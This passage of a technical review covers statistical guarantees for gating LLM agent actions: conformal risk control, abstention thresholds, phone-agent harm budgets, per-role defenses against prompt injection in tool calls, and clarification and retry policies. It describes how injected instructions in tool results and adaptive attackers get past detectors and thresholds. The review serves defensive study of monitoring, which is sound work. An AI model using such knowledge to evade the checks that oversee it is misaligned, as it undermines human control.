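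These figures are probably too favorable for real repositories. Gros and Devanbu discarded 407 of the 1,775 problems because they had no working repair, and nearly all of those came from LiveCodeBench. A probe can also score better on the pooled data by recognizing where a problem comes from, since GPT-4o solved 85% of the HumanEval+ problems and only 24% of those from real GitHub projects. When the probes had no training data from the GitHub projects, their skill on GPT-4o's code for those projects was at most 0.08, even after Platt scaling on the same projects. A developer who wants reliable line markings for an agent's edits will probably need labeled repairs from similar repositories.

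## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

If five of 100 accepted calibration cases are wrong, the true selective risk could still be 10%, because the sample may have been a lucky one. A developer who needs a risk below 5% therefore can't just pick the threshold at which the calibration set shows 5%. Instead, she can choose a tolerable risk ε and a small probability of failure δ, and look for a threshold t with

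Pr( selective risk at t ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.05, if she repeated the procedure on many fresh calibration sets, at most about one in 20 of the resulting thresholds would be too lenient. She can't tell from a single calibration set whether her threshold is one of them.

### How many cases a guarantee takes

Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts m calibration cases, of which k are wrong. If the cases are independent, k follows a binomial distribution. The upper confidence bound on the risk is the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. The threshold passes if this bound is at most ε.

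With no errors, the condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ δ. For a 5% risk at 95% confidence, 58 cases are just too few, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051, and 59 are enough. A 1% risk takes 299 cases. Every error raises the number:

| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed to certify 5% | Cases needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Only accepted cases count, so if the threshold accepts a fifth of all cases, the developer has to collect about 295 to get 59 accepted ones.

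In practice, a developer will test many thresholds and keep the one that passes with the highest coverage. Each test can pass an unsafe threshold by chance, and choosing the most lenient threshold that passes favors these lucky results. The simplest correction divides δ, the allowed probability of certifying an unsafe threshold, by the number of thresholds tested. With ten thresholds and δ = 0.05, each test gets 0.005, and certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 104 error-free cases instead of 59.

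Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids this correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and stopping at the first failure. The scan can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, a failure at a strict threshold, where few cases are accepted, ends the scan before it tests more lenient thresholds.

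### Certifying programs with generated tests

Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, applied the binomial bound to programs. They count a program as correct if

Pr( program(u) = v ) ≥ 1 − α

where u is a randomly generated test input and v is the right output. They call this α-code entailment. At α = 0 the program has to pass every test, and at α = 0.35, the value in their main experiments, it has to pass 65% of them. The procedure has four steps:

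1. Fuzz a reference solution, meaning a program known to be right, to get at least 600 pairs of inputs and outputs for each problem.
2. Have the model write a program for each problem, and score it by the average log-probability of its tokens.
3. Run the program on randomly drawn tests until a lower confidence bound on its pass rate reaches 1 − α, and count it as correct. If it hasn't got there after 150 tests, count it as wrong.
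4. Sort the calibration problems by score and search for the lowest threshold that meets the target.

Step 3 can count a bad program as correct. If the lower bound has confidence 1 − η, this happens to a bad program with probability at most η, so the two sources of error add up:

selective risk ≤ η + share of accepted programs that fail step 3

With η = 0.05 and a target of 0.30, the binomial bound on the second term has to be 0.25 or less. The search in step 4 halves the remaining range each time, so it tests about log₂ n thresholds, or 13 for the roughly 6,700 calibration problems in the largest experiment. Each of those 13 tests is allowed an error probability of δ/13. Jeong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is no higher than the bound the algorithm returns. If no threshold meets the target, the algorithm searches for the lowest bound and reports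 the one it finds.

Two details make the guarantee weaker than stated. First, the search picks each threshold based on the results of earlier tests, but dividing δ by 13 is only safe if the 13 thresholds are fixed in advance. A scan in fixed order would avoid this. Second, step 3 checks the bound after every test. With these settings, seven passes in a row are enough to clear it, and a program that truly passes just under 65% of tests will do that almost 5% of the time. If the same tests decide both when to stop and whether the program is correct, the program's further chances to clear the bound on later tests push the error above η.

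The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o from 2024, are now outdated. The table shows GPT-4o's results with δ = 0.1, averaged over random splits into calibration and test problems. APPS and Mercury are collections of programming problems.

| Problems | Target risk | Risk if everything is accepted | Risk among accepted programs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 34% |
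| HumanEval | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 16% |
| Mercury | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 100% |
| MBPP | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 100% |

On APPS, the method halves the risk but withholds two programs in three. On Mercury and MBPP, the target is so lenient that the method accepts nearly everything. On HumanEval, accepting every program would have met the target, but about 130 calibration problems are too few for the bound to guarantee this, so the method withholds 84% of the programs.

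Leaving out the test error η raised coverage on APPS to 46%, with an average risk of 0.28. The spread across splits suggests that about one split in six then exceeded the 0.30 target, more than the one in ten that δ allows. For DeepSeek-R1, whose programs had a risk of 0.23, coverage fell from 78% at a target of 0.25 to 52% at 0.20 and 8% at 0.15. With CodeLlama-13B, the algorithm found no threshold that met the 0.30 target. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the model's poorly calibrated score, but the model also solves only about one problem in 20.

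### Programs that fail a third of their tests

Setting α to 0.35 defines "correct" very leniently. One example task is to find the winner of a table-tennis queue, where the loser of each game goes to the back. The generated program simplifies the logic and gets some cases wrong, but it still counts as correct at α = 0.3.

This leniency may matter more than the main results suggest. In those results, the share of accepted programs that fail at least one test is 0.227, almost the same as the risk of 0.224, but this stricter figure uses only the tests drawn in step 3, which may be as few as seven. In a separate table that uses the original and fuzzed tests together, GPT-4o has a strict pass rate of 48.3% on APPS, compared with 57.7% at α = 0.3. About 16% of the programs that count as correct therefore fail at least one test. If the same were true of the accepted programs, about 35% of them would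 have a bug that the tests can find, which is above the 30% target. The true share may be lower, since accepted programs have higher scores.

A stricter α requires more tests. At α = 0.1, a program has to pass 29 tests in a row, and the limit of 150 tests rules out any α below about 0.02. With the lenient setting, fuzzing hardly improves the threshold. GPT-4o had the same risk and coverage on APPS with 21 tests per problem as with the full set. Fuzzed tests do help in evaluation, a use Jeong and colleagues call FuzzEval. Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 52.6% to 51.5% on the original tests, but trailed it by 48.0% to 48.3% with the fuzzed tests added.

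The method also needs reference solutions for the calibration problems. Developers have these for benchmarks but rarely for their own backlogs, and a threshold calibrated on contest problems is not guaranteed to hold for changes to a company's repository. Jeong and colleagues point out that a language model can write the tests instead, often without a reference. But Chen and colleagues found that such tests are often wrong, and an error in the expected output would undermine the guarantee.

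In another experiment, they averaged the token score with the program's pass rate on held-out tests, and GPT-3.5's risk on MBPP fell from 0.49 to 0.15 at 58% coverage. This combined score isn't available for a new task, because computing it requires the correct test outputs.

### Bounding the average loss

Conformal risk control bounds an average instead. Let the loss be 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or abstains. The method picks the lowest threshold at which

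( wrong actions among the n calibration cases + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ ε

The extra 1 in the numerator is the largest possible loss on the next case, whose outcome is unknown. To see why this works, suppose we knew that outcome too, and picked the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below ε. If every ordering of the cases is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, the next case has the same expected loss as any other, which is at most ε. The threshold we pick without knowing the outcome is at least as strict, so the expected loss on the next case is no higher. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which uses the method for reasoning problems, notes that exchangeable cases don't have to be independent.

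This guarantee needs fewer cases than the binomial bound. With n cases, the smallest possible budget is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% budget takes at least 19 cases instead of 59, and a 1% budget at least 99 instead of 299. But the guarantee is weaker, for two reasons.

First, the guarantee averages over calibration sets. If half of them led to a loss of 2% and half to 8%, the average would still meet a 5% limit. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes this guarantee from a bound that holds with high probability for one calibration size, and from a stricter one that holds for all sizes at once. A developer who keeps adding labeled cases and recomputing the threshold needs the stricter bound.

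Second, the loss is the share of all cases that end in an error, including cases in which the system abstains. A system that acts in 10% of cases and is wrong in half of those has a loss of 5% but a selective risk of 50%. A system that never acts has a loss of zero, so it meets any error budget.

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule to decide whether to release, withhold or escalate a model's answers to factual questions. Its method resamples calibration cases in batches to save model calls. The correction then depends on the number of batches, so a 5% budget requires at least 19.

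### A risk budget for a phone agent

*CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a 9-billion-parameter model estimates the action's risk from the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. If the estimate is below the calibrated threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise, a second model decides how to intervene.

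With a 5% harm budget, the conformal threshold was 0.952. On 1,075 held-out steps, the system executed 90% of the actions at this threshold, and 2.4% of all steps were both harmful and executed. With fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, it executed 86% to 89% of the actions, and the harm rate was 0.6% to 1.9%. The conformal threshold therefore used more of the harm budget but let the system execute only slightly more actions.

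With a 1% budget, Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful actions to 1% of all proposed actions, although they describe the limit as 1% of autonomous actions. The difference is small for this agent (2.4% of proposed actions against 2.7% of autonomous ones) because it executes most of what it proposes, but it would be large for a cautious agent that executes few of its proposals.

In another experiment, which compares two versions of the second model, the same threshold led to 5.7% harm, above the budget, at 93% coverage. The second model may have let through some actions that the threshold had blocked. The guarantee covers only the threshold rule, so a developer who lets actions go ahead in other ways has to include those ways in the calibration.

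On 150 harmful tasks written separately from the calibration data, CORA had a harm rate of 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for the phone agent AutoGLM on its own. The paper reports a "Goal Achievement Rate" of 80% for CORA and 44% for AutoGLM, but this metric is just coverage, the share of steps executed.

### When an average hides a bad group

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a risk budget for whole tool calls protects the wrong thing. In their example, an agent reads an invoice in an email and prepares a payment. The email may properly determine the amount, but hidden text in it should never determine the account. They therefore give each argument in a tool call a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's intent and the system lets that argument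 through.

If role r makes up a share pᵣ of all arguments, an overall budget of ε guarantees only that

violation rate in role r ≤ ε / pᵣ

and the limit is reached when all violations fall in that role. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their data, so an overall budget of 1% can allow violations in 8% of targets. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks that hide instructions in tool results, control with an overall budget of 10% kept violations at 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

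To address this, Rahman and colleagues run conformal risk control separately for each role, with its own threshold and budget. Each role then needs enough calibration examples. The calibration sets had 145 to 531 targets per model, which made a 1% budget possible. Credentials were too rare, with at most 22 per set, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with targets and commands. The guarantee then holds only for the pool as a whole, and the risk for credentials could still exceed the budget. To get a guarantee that holds for all groups at once with high probability, they divide δ among the groups and use the binomial bound for each.

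The results in the table are averages across six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recorded runs. "Tasks completed" is calculated as if the system rejected every call with a flagged argument.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold for all | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
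| Simple per-argument rule | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| One conformal threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The per-role method stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks it would have completed without a defense. Restoring flagged arguments to trusted values instead raises task completion to 25.2%.

Whether a system meets the budget also depends on how common attacks are. The violation rate is the share of arguments under attack multiplied by the share of those attacks that succeed. In the benchmarks, 85% to 94% of targets were under attack. If only 1% were under attack in real use, a system that let every attack through would still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues offer a version calibrated only on attacked arguments, which is better suited to settings where attacks are rare. None of these guarantees covers the choice of tool, the order of calls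 or actions the agent leaves out.

### When no threshold can meet the target

An agent that is usually wrong has to abstain often, however good its confidence score is. Let μ be its error rate without abstention and p its coverage. Errors among the accepted cases make up at most εp of all cases, and the rejected cases contain at most 1 − p more. So μ ≤ εp + (1 − p), which gives

share of abstentions ≥ (μ − ε) / (1 − ε)

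Only a score that ranks every error below every success can reach this minimum abstention rate. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, so a 10% risk would require abstaining on at least 70% of them. For GPT-4o on APPS, with a risk of 0.43 and a target of 0.30, the minimum is 19%. The actual rate was 66% because the ranking was imperfect and the bound includes safety margins.

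Kotte derives this limit and tests how often certification succeeds in practice. The experiments use six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to extract names, answer questions, classify text and fill in JSON fields. At targets of up to 20%, the three bounds certified only 51, 72 and 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Certification was easy for JSON extraction, where the error rate was 3%, but no combination was certified on one set of search questions where 80% of answers were wrong.

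Some of these failures were avoidable. The loosest of the three bounds, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs 150 error-free cases to certify a risk of at most 10% at 90% confidence, whereas the exact binomial bound needs 22. Kotte's scan may start at a threshold with only 20 accepted cases, where even the binomial bound can't certify 10%. Because the scan stops at the first failure, it can end before reaching a threshold that would have passed.

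When thresholds were moved to new datasets, the risk among accepted outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. Error rates on the new datasets were 40% to 84%. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error missed the target just as often. Kotte also proves that if a system sees outcomes only for the outputs it releases, and conditions can change in any way, no method can guarantee the target unless it never releases anything. Agents are normally in this situation, since nobody finds out whether a blocked payment would have been right. A guarantee therefore requires someone to check blocked actions too.

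### Guarantees for a stream of decisions

The owner of a deployed agent may want the error budget to hold after every decision. Repeating a binomial test after each new case increases the chance that an unsafe threshold will pass at some point. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses a test based on betting, which remains valid whenever it is checked.

Each threshold starts with a stake of 1. Each output that the threshold would release multiplies the stake by 1 + λε if the output is right and by 1 − λ(1 − ε) if it is wrong, where λ is the size of the bet. If the true selective risk is ε or more, the stake can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality its probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. A stake that reaches 1/δ is therefore evidence that the threshold's risk is below ε.

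For ε = δ = 0.05 and the largest possible bet, the stake reaches 20 after 59 correct outputs, the same number the binomial bound requires, but a single error wipes it out. Halving the bet raises the number to 116, and an error then halves the stake. Khosravi and Huo set λ from the results so far. With a 5% budget, their formula gives bets so small that certification takes more than 1,000 correct outputs in a row. They test 15 thresholds in parallel, divide δ among them and use the most lenient threshold that has passed.

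The method is meant for small specialist models that keep training while in use. In live tests on five combinations of model and benchmark, with training between rounds, none of 100 repeated streams exceeded the error budget, and the system released at least half of the outputs. Across 480 streams from eight benchmarks, neither this method nor standard conformal risk control exceeded the budget, but the standard method released nothing in 26 of 48 settings. The new method also released nothing in 9 of 16 tests with unfavorable orderings of the data, which contradicts Khosravi and Huo's claim that it is the only method that both stays within budget and keeps acting in every test. The theorem also allows the risk to exceed ε by a margin that is largest at the start and shrinks as the system releases more outputs.

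The method also requires an automatic check that definitively passes or fails each output, including those the system withholds. If the check is fast enough to run before release, the system can block whatever fails and needs no threshold. The guarantee is useful when the results arrive later, for example from a slow test suite.

### What breaks exchangeability in agents

Lin and colleagues point out that calibrating a threshold for single steps gives no guarantee for the whole run, because each action changes what comes next. If each step has a 1% chance of a harmful action, up to 20% of 20-step runs contain one. Feng and colleagues keep all steps of a run in the same data split, which prevents near-duplicates from making the test too easy, but they still limit risk per step. To get a guarantee for whole runs, a developer can count each run once, with a loss of 1 if any executed step was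 harmful. The 59 or 299 error-free cases must then be complete runs.

Abstaining also changes the rest of the run, because after a blocked call the agent may try another route and reach situations that never occurred in the calibration runs. Rahman and colleagues used recorded runs, so their results don't include this effect.

A model update changes both the agent's actions and the scores it gets, so a threshold calibrated on the old version has no guarantee for the new one. The betting test can continue through updates if each update uses only past outcomes, but the evidence for a threshold may become outdated if the model suddenly gets worse.

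New tools and apps change the mix of cases an agent handles. Feng and colleagues propose weighting each calibration case by its app's share of current use divided by its share of the calibration data. This can correct for changes in how often people use known apps, but not for apps missing from the calibration data, which have no cases to weight. More generally, if the total variation distance between the old and new cases is D, the expected loss can rise from ε to at most ε + D. With D = 0.1, a 1% limit becomes 11%, so the bound is useful only for tiny shifts.

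Even without a guarantee, thresholds can still work on new tools. Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of the four groups of tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and tested on the fourth. The per-role thresholds met a 2% budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool group, while a single conformal threshold met it in 12.

Attackers can cause a larger shift by adapting to the defense. Removing the attacker's exact text from the evidence lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than chance. With its threshold left unchanged, the simple per-argument rule then let through violations in 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the per-role thresholds on the new attacks brought violations back under 0.1%, but because the detector was so poor, the system had to block or change 84% of the harmless arguments.

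## Choosing what the agent does instead of acting

When an agent's confidence score falls below the threshold, the right response depends on why the score is low. Drawing more samples from the model can't clarify an ambiguous request, and asking the user seldom supplies technical knowledge the model lacks.

| Why the agent may be wrong | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several plausible readings | Ask the user | The user's time |
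| A fact is missing that a document, search or test could supply | Gather more evidence | More steps |
| The model can do the task, but this attempt went badly | Retry or restart | Another run |
| The task is too hard for this model | Pass it to a stronger model | More compute |
| No model is reliable enough for the harm a mistake would do | Hand it to a person | A reviewer's time |
| The request rests on a false premise, or no available tool can do it | Decline and explain why | The task stays undone |

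A single confidence score doesn't show whether the agent lacks knowledge or the request is ambiguous, but comparing the agent's samples with a stronger model's sometimes does. If the agent's samples disagree but the stronger model answers consistently, the agent probably lacks knowledge. If the stronger model's answers also split between two readings of the request, the request is probably ambiguous.

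Asking and declining are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent can't carry out the request as written. AskBench, one of the benchmarks in *CLEAT* (2026), therefore separates requests with missing information from requests with false premises. When a customer wants to move a booking, the agent should ask for a missing date, but if the booking doesn't exist, it should say so.

### Choosing a question by its value

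Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, built SAGE-Agent, which uses the definitions of the available tools to decide what to ask. The model writes several candidate calls and marks the arguments it can't determine as unknown. Each argument then gets a certainty:

- 1 if the call specifies it
- 1/n if it is unknown and has n possible values
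- a tiny constant (0.0001 in the experiments) if it is unknown and its range is unlimited

The certainty of a candidate call is the product over its arguments. A question divides the candidates into groups, one for each possible answer, and its value is

value = sum of the highest certainty in each group − highest certainty now

The agent subtracts λ from a question's score for each time it has already asked about the same parameter, then picks the question with the highest resulting score. If that score is less than α times the certainty of the best call, the agent stops asking and executes the call. The experiments used λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

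Suppose a user asks an agent to "cancel my subscription" but has three subscriptions, each of which the agent can pause or end permanently. The six candidate calls each have a certainty of 1/6. Asking which subscription the user means has a value of 3/6 − 1/6 = 0.33, and asking whether to pause or end it has a value of 2/6 − 1/6 = 0.17, so the agent asks which subscription. The answer leaves two calls with a certainty of 1/2 each, and asking whether to pause or end the subscription now has a value of 0.5. Asking which subscription again would score −0.5.

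This scheme doesn't penalize the first question about any parameter, so only α represents the user's time, and it leaves out the harm of a wrong call. The earlier formula can account for both. If an answer raises the probability of a correct call from p to p′, an agent that would otherwise act gains (p′ − p)(b + c) by asking, and it should ask if this gain exceeds the penalty for interrupting the user. With b = 1, raising the probability from 0.9 to 1 gains 1.0 if the penalty for a mistake, c, is 9, but only 0.11 if c is 0.1. If the penalty for an interruption is 0.5, the agent should ask in the first case and act in the second.

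Suri and colleagues present their method as cleanly separating uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model predicts. The drawback is that when the model wrongly guesses an argument instead of marking it as unknown, the method counts the argument as fully certain and the agent doesn't ask the user about it. Catching such guesses still requires a token-probability score.

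To test the agent, they built ClarifyBench, a set of roughly 700 tasks involving documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. Some requests are fully specified, some are ambiguous and some are impossible as written. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the paper, coverage means the share of tool calls with correct parameters.

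| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions per task, ambiguous | Questions per task, fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a question tool | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 2.94 |
| Prompt to anticipate ambiguity | 54.3% | 2.07 | 2.14 |
| Prompt with tool definitions | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

The "7–39%" gain in correct calls in SAGE-Agent's abstract is relative, and against the best baseline it amounts to four percentage points. The abstract also gives a 1.5- to 2.7-fold reduction in questions, but the range on ambiguous requests is 1.5 to 2.5, and the 2.7 matches the result for fully specified ones. SAGE-Agent's clearest advantage is therefore that it asks fewer questions, though it still asked about one per task when the request was complete. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 accounted for some of the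 reduction, cutting questions by 18% to 27% while changing the other measures by less than 3%.

The same certainty can serve as a training signal. In the When2Call benchmark, a model must choose whether to call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. Suri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models on 9,000 of its examples. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by the certainty of the best candidate, and the reward for a question by one minus that certainty.

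| Accuracy on When2Call | Untrained | Ordinary reward | Reward weighted by certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, free response | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| 7B model, free response | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| 3B model, most probable option | 34.5% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| 7B model, most probable option | 35.3% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

Ordinary training also achieved 18.5 points of the rise from 36.5% to 65.2%. When the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the four options, weighting by certainty did worse than the ordinary reward. These results come from the best of three training runs, so the typical gain is probably smaller. The weighted reward depends on whether the agent was uncertain when it asked a question, not on whether the question was useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding questions that narrow down the user's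 goal.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A developer can also have the agent report its doubt about the request separately from its doubt about the next action. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the agent writes two numbers at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if at least one detail is open and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the chance that the next action makes progress, given the agent's understanding of the goal. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask for clarification.

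The test used WebShop and ALFWorld, with half the tasks made vague, for example by removing the color from a shopping request or the object from a household instruction. If the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full version. In the table, precision is the share of tasks where the agent asked a question and needed to, out of all tasks where it asked one. Recall is the share of vague tasks where the agent asked.

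| Model | Shopping, precision | Shopping, recall | Household, precision | Household, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The paper measures performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Using two confidence numbers gave an average F1 about 0.28 higher than using one, and 0.21 higher than using one that also stayed in the agent's memory. But an agent that asked about every task would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, while the method averaged 0.46 on shopping tasks and 0.68 on household tasks. On household tasks, it still distinguished vague requests from complete ones better than chance, with 62% to 76% accuracy. On shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7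 and DeepSeek exceeded 50%. A likely reason is that "put something in container" is obviously incomplete, whereas a request for a shirt below a certain price looks like an ordinary request from someone who doesn't care about the color.

The extra writing may also reduce task success, which fell on average from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the two numbers. The paper attributes this to "capability dilution", in which the agent reasons about whether the request is complete and neglects the task. With about 2,500 runs per method, a fall of 1.6 points could also be due to chance.

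A success rate based only on the final state can miss an agent's failure to ask for clarification, because a guess is sometimes right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 successful runs by four computer-use agents on tasks designed to need clarification. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices. The agent got an answer from the user before choosing in only three runs.

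### Restarting after a low final score

If the request is clear and the attempt has gone badly, the agent can change course during the run or finish and start again. Li and colleagues compared these options on web research with two models and three benchmarks. For changing course, they used the dual-process method, in which the agent reflects whenever its confidence drops below 0.8. For restarting, they used BrowseConf-Neg, in which the agent finishes its run and, if its final confidence is below 0.9, starts over with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

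For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with each further attempt. The precision and recall of the confidence scores may explain why. The table converts their averages into approximate counts for 100 runs, of which 62 would fail.

| Rule | Runs flagged | Failures among them | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
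| Halfway, confidence below 0.8 | 56 | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway, confidence below 0.9 | 93 | 60 | 33 |
| At the end, confidence below 0.8 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| At the end, confidence below 0.9 | 53 | 47 | 6 |

Applying the stricter rule halfway through would interrupt nearly every run, including 33 of the 38 that would have succeeded. Using the same cutoff at the end would restart 47 failed runs and only six successful ones. But about 15 failed runs end with a confidence of 0.9 or more and would not be restarted, so roughly a third of the answers accepted the first time would be wrong.

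The comparison doesn't include an agent that restarts at random, so part of the gain may come from having more attempts. Li and colleagues also limit their advice to web research. A coding agent needs a clean copy of its environment before it can restart. Confidence halfway through was more informative on their terminal tasks, so stopping early may help more on those tasks.

### Regenerating doubtful code

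Retrying helps only if the new attempt is likely to be better than the old one. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. A probe on the model's hidden states estimated how much sampled programs would differ in behavior. If the estimate for the first program exceeded a threshold, the software sampled new programs until one fell below it, with a maximum of five attempts. A second policy regenerated the program until it passed the tests.

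| Share of problems solved | First program | Retry on uncertainty | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

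Retrying when uncertain made five of the six results worse. Rakasi and colleagues explain that the first program came from greedy decoding and its replacements from random sampling, so a weak score often led the software to replace a correct program with a wrong one. The only result that improved was for the model with the lowest starting accuracy, which had few correct programs that retrying could replace.

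The size of the effect is uncertain. The HumanEval test had only 31 problems, so two of the three declines there are one problem each. The gains in the last column are also too favorable, because the retry loop appears to use the same tests that decide the final score. A developer with a complete set of tests can run them on every program and doesn't need an uncertainty score. When confidence is low, the agent should run a check that provides new information, such as a test, before it replaces its work.

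### Passing problems to a larger model

A larger model is another source of new information, and a cascade calls it only when the smaller ones seem to have failed. In the cascade that Wei and colleagues built for programming contests, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B first write five programs each. Every program gets up to a set number of repairs based on the public tests, the few examples that come with a problem. The software then computes

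score = 0.5 × share of programs that pass the public tests − 0.5 × normalized entropy

where the entropy is that of the behavioural clusters among the passing programs, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. If eight of ten programs pass and the normalized entropy is 0.2, the score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, just enough to accept a program from the largest cluster. Below 0.3, the problem goes to Qwen3-Coder-485B, which writes 15 programs.

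The cascade solved 86.1% of problems, compared with 87.7% when the large model handled everything with 20 samples and repeated repairs, and it used 64.9% less computation. The small models gave the final answer on 69.8% of the problems and got 92.1% of those right. Of every 100 problems, about 5.5 end with a wrong program from a small model and never reach the large model, and another 8.4 reach the large model but still fail.

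| Threshold | Problems kept by the small models | Right among those | Solved overall | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 82% | 79.2% | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 92% | 86.1% | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 93% | 86.5% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 95% | 86.7% | 0.46 |

The relative cost is the cascade's cost as a share of the cost of running the large model alone. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the cascade's cost by almost a third and lets it solve only 0.6% more of the problems.

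Both halves of the score are necessary. With entropy alone, the cascade solved 79.0%, because two or three surviving programs can agree by chance when most have failed the public tests. With the public tests alone, it solved 68.8%, because programs that pass a few examples may still behave differently on other inputs. Replacing the two small models with Qwen3-Coder-30B alone gave 81.8%, because the single model more often produced matching programs that were wrong.

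### Declining bugs and filtering patches

An agent can decline before it starts work, after it has finished, or both. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested both options on 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. The repair agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt counted as a success if its patch passed a hidden test.

Before any repair, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug report without access to the code and predicts "success" or "failure". If the probability of "success" is below 0.5, the system does not attempt a repair. The prompt includes five guidelines that the researchers drew from 50 other bugs, such as whether the report points to the relevant code and whether the fix is likely to be small.

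After the repair, the software discards patches that break the build or existing tests. A model then writes a specification of what a correct fix should do, based on the report and the original files, and a second call judges the patch against it. A rejected patch gets a confidence score of zero, and an accepted patch gets the average token probability of the response. The judge accepted 64% of the bad patches without the specification and 28% with it.

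The specification can also be wrong. One report asked for a different number format in a particular case, but the generated specification left out the condition. The judge then accepted a patch that changed the format everywhere.

Declining bugs raised the success rate of a single patch from 11% to 21%. Adding the strictest patch filter, which keeps only the tenth of patches with the highest confidence, raised it to 53%. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that the two checks complement each other because a model shown a finished patch readily accepts it as correct, whereas a model shown only the bug report assesses the report's quality.

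Abstaining loses many fixes the agent could have made. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, but only about 17 of these passed the first check. The strictest patch filter let through only 16% of correct patches. A system might recover some of the lost fixes by asking the reporter for missing details instead of declining the bug. The reports that passed averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for the others, and several guidelines concern whether the report is complete.

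For bugs with a test that reproduces the fault, showing a developer several patches worked better than filtering them. On 50 such bugs, half of the patches that passed the test were acceptable, and the best filter raised that share to 65%. Showing four passing patches gave a 74% chance that at least one was acceptable, but the developer then had to read all four.

### How much a reviewer has to read

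Whether a strict filter is worthwhile depends on how long a review takes and how much a good fix saves. Suppose a developer reviews one patch per bug at 15 minutes each. The Google success rates then give these totals for the 174 bugs:

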